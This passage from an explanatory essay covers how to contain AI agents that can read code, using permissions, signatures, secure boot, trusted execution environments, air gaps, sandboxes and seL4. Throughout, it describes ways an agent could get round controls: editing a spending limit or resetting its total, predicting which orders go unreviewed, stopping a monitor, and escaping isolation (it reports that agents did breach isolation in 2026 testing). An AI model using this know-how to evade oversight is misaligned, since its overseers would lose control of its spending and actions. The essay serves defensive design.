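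| Sandbox or virtual machine | Yes | The agent can't reach a flaw in the isolation software |
| seL4 kernel | Yes | The hardware, the setup and a small amount of unproved code are correct |
| Physical disconnection | Yes | Nobody carries harmful output to a connected computer |

"Yes" means only that the design doesn't need secrecy. The boundary still fails if its assumption is false.

### Repairing the ones that fail

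A program that only has to check a password can store the hash of a long random one, as the `unlock` function does earlier. If the program has to use a secret, the owner needs to keep that secret outside the program.

A hidden rule fails if an agent that knows it can tell which of its actions nobody will check. Suppose a company reviews one in 20 of an agent's orders by hand, and picks the orders whose numbers are divisible by 20. Anyone who reads the code can predict which orders won't be reviewed. The company can fix this by having a server pick orders at random after the agent has submitted them. Even if the agent reads all the code, it then learns only that each order has a 5% chance of review. If it places 30 improper orders, the chance that a reviewer sees at least one is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%.

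The way to fix a check in editable software is to put both the check and whatever it protects out of the agent's reach. The other boundaries in the table do this in different ways.

### Permissions, signatures and secure boot

To open a file, a program has to go through the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware. The kernel checks which account the program is running under and whether that account may read, change or run the file. The processor keeps ordinary programs out of the kernel's memory, so they can't skip the check or alter its result. Anyone can download the Linux code that does this, but knowing how it works doesn't give them access to files their account may not open.

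Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper also recommends least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs. An agent that summarises invoices needs to read one folder, but it doesn't need to change the accounting software or connect to the bank. If it can't do those things, what it learns from reading the software matters much less.

Permissions usually fail because someone set them up badly. An agent running as an administrator can change them. Another program can also accidentally give an agent access. For example, a backup tool with access to everything might overwrite a protected file with an old one whenever the agent requests it.

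A digital signature lets a computer detect changes to a program. The program's maker has a private key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a program F, the maker computes its hash, H(F), and uses the private key to turn this into a signature, s. Before running F, the computer checks that

Verify(public key, H(F), s) = true

Changing the two bytes that hold the discount threshold in the first section would produce a different hash, so the old signature wouldn't match. The agent can read F, the public key, and the code that checks the signature, but to sign its own version it would need the private key, which never has to be on its computer.

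A signature shows who approved a program, but not whether the program has flaws. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the computer must also refuse versions below a minimum number. Signatures protect the computer only while nobody can break the cryptography behind them. The weaknesses announced in December 2026 reportedly affect elliptic-curve cryptography, which many signature schemes use.

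The software that checks signatures needs protection too, or an agent could replace it. Secure boot solves this by starting from code that nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how this works in AMD's server processors. A small security processor on the chip starts up using built-in code. That code checks the next piece of software before running it, and each piece then checks the one after it. If an agent changed a later piece, the check on that piece would fail.

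### Keys the agent can use but not copy

A company can keep a key on a server that does whatever the key is needed for, such as signing documents or paying bills. The agent sends requests and gets results, but the key never reaches its machine. Security then depends on which requests the server accepts and whether the agent can get into the server another way, as it could when Quarkslab left a path to its server open.

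A hardware security module is a separate chip or box that stores a key and uses it on request, but has no command for revealing it. An agent that controls the computer can still send the module requests, but only until someone unplugs the module or withdraws the agent's access. The module can also limit how many signatures it makes. If it allows ten a day, an agent with three days of access gets at most 30, whereas an agent that copied the key could keep signing until the owner noticed and replaced the key.

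Encryption protects stored data if the key is kept separately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of a model) and stricter isolation among the company's precautions while developing GPT-6 Astra. Knowing the encryption method wouldn't help someone who had copied an encrypted checkpoint but not its key.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is an area of memory that the processor protects from everything else on the computer. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that many designs also encrypt this memory. Cloud customers use these environments to protect their data from the company that owns the machine. To contain an agent, the program that enforces a limit would run inside the environment and the agent would run outside it. The agent then couldn't read the program's memory, or change it without being detected, even if it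 had administrator rights over the rest of the machine.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains one widely used design that protects a whole virtual machine. The design treats the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, as an attacker. A security processor on the chip creates a separate encryption key for each virtual machine, and the hypervisor never gets these keys.

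The design also offers remote attestation, which lets someone elsewhere check what is running before trusting it with a secret:

1. The security processor computes a hash of the virtual machine's contents as it starts.
2. It signs a report containing that hash with a key derived from a secret built into the chip.
3. The person checking verifies the signature using certificates from AMD.
4. They compare the hash with the one they expect.
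5. If both are right, they send the secret over an encrypted connection.

Publishing the source code makes attestation more useful, because other people can inspect the program, build it and compute the expected hash. But the hash only identifies the program. Asad and colleagues point out that the processor will report the correct hash even if the program has a backdoor.

The environment also can't guarantee that the program keeps running, since whoever controls the machine can switch it off. This does little harm to a spending limit if no payment can happen without the program. It's a serious problem for a program that watches the agent and raises an alarm, because an agent that controls the machine could stop it.

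Everyone who relies on this design has to trust AMD's manufacturing, firmware and handling of keys. Asad and colleagues describe this as replacing trust in many parties with trust concentrated in one. That trust has already proved misplaced for one generation of chips.

AMD wanted to stop an attacker who broke into old firmware from passing it off as new. In simplified form, the chip takes a secret seed and hashes it 255 − v times to make the key for firmware version v:

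key for version v = H(H(…H(seed)…)), with 255 − v hashes

Version 10's key is the seed hashed 245 times, and version 11's is the seed hashed 244 times. Someone with version 11's key can hash it once more to get version 10's, but someone with version 10's key can't compute version 11's. A flaw in version 10 therefore doesn't expose the key for version 11. Knowing how the scheme works doesn't weaken it, as long as the seed stays secret.

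AMD didn't publish how the chip protected the seed. When Shen and Qin reverse engineered the protection on the first processors to use this scheme, they found a gap and extracted the seed using software alone. They could then forge a valid report for any firmware version. The attack requires control over the machine's firmware, so an agent with an ordinary account couldn't use it. The attack is still a good argument for open design, because the flaw was in the undocumented protection rather than the published scheme.

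Other attacks need physical access. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that in TEE.fail, academic researchers extracted keys from both Intel's and AMD's environments by placing a device between the processor and its memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation, because its design doesn't cover physical attacks. An agent that acts only through software can't install such a device, but someone with physical access to the machine could. Software outside the environment can also learn something from how long operations take inside it.

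### Physical disconnection

An air-gapped computer has no network connection, so an agent that can read every file on it still has no way to send anything to another machine.

The main weakness of an air gap is that people want to use the agent's work, so someone has to carry the results out, perhaps on a USB stick. If the result is a program and they run it on a connected computer, the agent's code has crossed the gap without needing any flaw in the software. A document or a list of figures is safer, but someone still has to decide whether to act on it.

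Disconnecting the agent also has drawbacks. A company that wants an air gap usually has to pay to run an open-weight model on its own hardware, and the agent can't look anything up online.

According to DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study from the US military's research agency, air gaps and obscurity traditionally protected embedded systems, the computers built into machines such as aircraft. Makers then began using more off-the-shelf software in these systems, and reverse engineering tools improved. Better tools threaten a disconnected system much less than a connected one.

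### Isolation software is compiled code too

Most agents work inside a sandbox or a virtual machine. A sandbox restricts what a program can get the operating system to do. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a hypervisor keeps it separate from the real computer. Neither relies on unreadable code for security, and many popular ones are open source.

Sandboxes and hypervisors are programs, often large ones, and they contain an agent only if it can't reach a flaw that would let it out. Reading the code makes such a flaw easier to find. In closed products, finding one used to require someone who could read machine code, which kept some people from looking, but agents make that obstacle smaller.

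It was never a very big obstacle. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* gives two figures. In the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, 46.5% come from vendors that don't release source code. And more than 48% of the zero-days that Google tracked in 2025 were in proprietary enterprise software. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a fix is available.)

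Google's *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 43 of 90 zero-days (47.8%) in enterprise technology, but did not count how many of the products were closed source. Some enterprise products are open, and the other 47 zero-days include flaws in operating systems, several of which are closed. Both percentages show that attackers regularly found usable flaws without the vendor publishing any source code. Neither shows whether closed software is more or less safe than open software, since that would depend on how much of each there is and how hard people attack it.

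Attackers sometimes get the source code anyway. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which intruders targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code, which they could use to find new flaws in the companies' products.

The same report covers attackers' escapes from browser sandboxes in 2025. They all went through parts of the operating system or hardware-specific software that the sandboxed code could still reach, and none used a general flaw in the sandbox itself. A well-made sandbox can therefore fail because of something it was built on, so whoever sets one up needs to consider everything the agent can send data to.

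Recent models are good at finding these flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview found one in a hypervisor that cloud services use. The flaw let a program inside the virtual machine write to memory outside it, even though the hypervisor was written in a language designed to prevent such errors. The model couldn't turn the flaw into a working escape. By September 2026, according to OpenAI, experts had found that GPT-6 Astra without its usual safeguards could run its own code in hardened browsers and gain extra privileges on hardened operating systems.

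Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which a security company gave the model real, current products with no planted flaws. The model reverse engineered parts of an up-to-date phone's system software and found that an app with permission to *read* text messages could also change or delete them. The permission system was sensibly designed, but the code that enforced it was flawed.

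Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither model solved any in the hardest group. Irregular concludes that Astra's abilities didn't extend to fully hardened targets. Its browser test ran with the sandbox off, so a complete attack would have needed a separate sandbox escape. But Quarkslab notes that agents breached isolation during testing in 2026.

The best response is to give the agent less code that could contain a flaw, for example by using a virtual machine without a network card, a graphics processor or shared folders. A second layer also helps if it fails for different reasons. If an agent has a 5% chance of escaping from each of two independent layers, it has a 0.25% chance of escaping from both. But if both layers depend on the same kernel, one flaw in that kernel may be enough to escape from both, and the chance could be close to 5%.

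### What the seL4 proofs guarantee

Testing, the usual way to look for flaws, can show that a program has them but not that it has none. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel whose developers instead wrote a precise specification of what it should do, and then a computer-checked mathematical proof that its code does exactly that.

The central proof covers every situation the kernel could be in and every request a program could make:

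for every state s and request r, what the C code does is something the specification allows

A second proof connects the C code to the compiled binary, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Other proofs show that the specification isolates programs from each other. For example, if a program has no permission to change some data and has been given no way to get it, no sequence of requests will let the program change that data. According to the seL4 project, similar proofs cover reading other programs' data and interfering with their access to resources. Not every proof is available for every type of processor.

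These proofs explain why publishing the code is harmless. They cover every request, including the ones that a perfectly informed attacker would choose. Even a much better model than any that exists today couldn't find an exception to a true theorem by reading the kernel.

It can turn up a false assumption. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (processor instructions written by hand) are correct on ARM processors, with a similar amount on others.
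- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as described, and the kernel manages its caches properly.
- The developers identified all the conditions needed for the kernel's own use of memory. The proof checker can't confirm that this list is complete.
- Devices such as network cards, which can write to memory directly, either aren't present or behave properly.
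- For keeping data private, no information leaks through timing. The developers know that this isn't true in general, so the proof doesn't cover such leaks.

The developers report no failures of correctness in the roughly 10,000 lines of proved code since they finished the main proof in 2009, but they have found small defects in every category of unproved code. This is consistent with the proofs working, and it suggests that an attacker is more likely to find flaws in the unproved code. Greater capability doesn't help an agent attack the proved part, but it may well help the agent do better than earlier attackers against the start-up code, the hardware and the device drivers.

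In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues describe a military project in which they put seL4 on a small drone and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. To test the approach, they gave a team of professional hackers the design documents, the source code, the binaries and the results of the project's own analysis.

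Before the changes, the hackers had quickly taken over the helicopter's computers. Afterwards, they spent six weeks trying to get in and failed. They were then given access to one isolated part of the system, which ran the camera, but they couldn't get out of it or disrupt anything else. DARPA repeated the attack during a flight with two test pilots on board, with the same result.

Only part of the helicopter's software was proved correct. Its flight-control computer ran an ordinary commercial operating system, but the only way to reach it from outside was through the computer running seL4. This is encouraging for containment because a small proved part can protect a much larger unproved one.

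The helicopter project also shows the limits of such a proof. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user could give any order, including one that would crash the aircraft, and they accepted that an attacker could always jam the radio. Similarly, seL4 enforces whatever permissions someone has set, so if an agent has permission to send payments, the kernel will deliver all of them, including harmful ones.

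Running an ordinary agent on seL4 would also be difficult, because most agents are built for a full operating system such as Linux and a processor with several cores. seL4's developers list multi-core support and one kind of virtual machine support among the parts that weren't proved and have had defects. A company could more easily use seL4 for a small, separate device that checks what the agent sends out.

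### How much a delay is worth

The one good argument left for opacity is delay, and the measured reading times give some idea of which secrets it can protect.

The three best agents tested by Doria and colleagues needed about 11 minutes to understand a small unprotected program. In *AI Agents defeat obfuscated JavaScript in 10 minutes*, Savchenko reports that an agent recovered readable source code from two obfuscated files in 10 and 20 minutes. The files were web scripts, not machine code. Savchenko first published the experiment on the blog of AfterPack, a software vendor. Quarkslab's agents averaged about 45 minutes on protected code, and the large compressor in SRE-Bench took over an hour and a half even though it was unprotected. So 10 to 20 minutes is a fair estimate for small programs but too low for large ones.

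This table uses 20 minutes and some typical lifetimes:

| Secret | Useful life | Life left after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One-time login code | 30 seconds | None |
| Temporary access token | 1 hour | 67% |
| Answers to a test in progress | 2 hours | 83% |
| Copy protection for a game's first month | 30 days | 99.95% |
| Rule for valid serial numbers | 5 years | 99.999% |

Even if reading took ten times as long, the last two rows would hardly change. The token and the test answers would be safe, at least from an agent that took the average time.

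A program normally calculates each new login code from a key that lasts for years, so an agent that has spent 20 minutes finding the key can immediately produce every later code. Frequently replacing a secret therefore isn't enough if the program that produces it stays the same. The owner would have to change the program itself every few minutes, thoroughly enough to make the agent's earlier work useless.

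Averages also overstate the delay, since an attacker can run many agents at once and needs only one to finish. Suppose one agent takes an hour on average to reverse engineer a program, with the same chance of success in every minute. It has a 15% chance of finishing within ten minutes. With 20 independent agents, the chance that at least one finishes by then is 1 − e^(−20 × 10/60), or about 96%.

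A long-lived secret is safe only if someone stops the agent before the delay runs out:

time to read the program > time to notice + time to respond

If an agent needs 11 minutes to read the code, a company has enough time to stop it, provided the company gets an alert as soon as the agent opens a decompiler and can shut it down within five minutes. Even a delay of several hours is too short if nobody checks the logs until the next morning. The company also has to make sure that the agent can't copy the program to a computer that nobody is watching.

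Short sessions can help in the same way. An agent that answers one customer's question in a two-minute session, then starts afresh with no saved files, may never have time to analyse the software around it. The time limit and lack of storage provide most of that protection, but both are more effective when the code is slow to read.

### One spending limit in three places

Suppose a company lets an agent buy office supplies and wants it to spend no more than $500 a day. The rule is to refuse any order that would take the day's total above $500. The agent has the full source code in every case.

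In the simplest version, a program on the agent's own computer enforces the rule, and the program is in a folder where the agent can change files. The agent could edit the limit, such as the $100 cap in the previous section. The program also has to store how much the agent has already spent. If that total is in an ordinary file, the agent can instead reset it to zero without understanding any machine code. Moving the computer's clock forward a day might also work.

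The company could sign the program and stop the agent from changing the file. But the total and the clock need the same protection, and the signature doesn't cover the program's memory while it runs. If the program runs under the agent's account, the agent may be able to use a debugger to change the limit in memory.

If the program runs under a separate account, the operating system can stop the agent from accessing the program's memory, the spending total and the company's card number, which the agent could otherwise use with a different program. This makes the local version reasonably strong, provided the agent doesn't have administrator rights or find a flaw in the operating system it shares with the program.

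In the last version, a separate server has the card number, the total and the clock, and the agent can only send it orders:

```python
def order(cents, shop):
    with lock:                       # handle one order at a time
        total = spent_on(server_date())
        if cents <= 0 or total + cents > 50_000:
            return "refused"
        record(cents)
    return pay(CARD, cents, shop)
```

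The company could publish this code without giving the agent a way round the limit, but only because the code is correct. Without the test for `cents <= 0`, an order for minus $400 could lower the recorded total and leave the agent with $900 to spend. Without the lock, two orders for $300 sent at the same moment might each be checked against a total of zero, and both would go through. An agent that can read the code would probably notice either mistake quickly. Hiding the code would be a poor substitute for fixing the mistakes, because an agent that can't read it might still find them by trying odd orders.

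| What the agent tries | Editable program | Signed program, agent's account | Separate server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the limit in the file | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Resetting the total | Works if it can edit the record | Works if it can edit the record | Fails |
| Changing the limit in memory | Works | May work | Fails |
| Using the card with other software | Works if it can read the number | Works if it can read the number | Fails |
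| Exploiting a mistake in the rule | Works | Works | Works |

The server's limit covers only the card it holds. If the agent can also log in to a shop that has saved another card, it can spend more there. It can also spend the full $500 every day on things the company doesn't need. But if the card is the agent's only source of money and the server works as intended, the company can lose at most $15,000 over a 30-day month, however well the agent understands the code.
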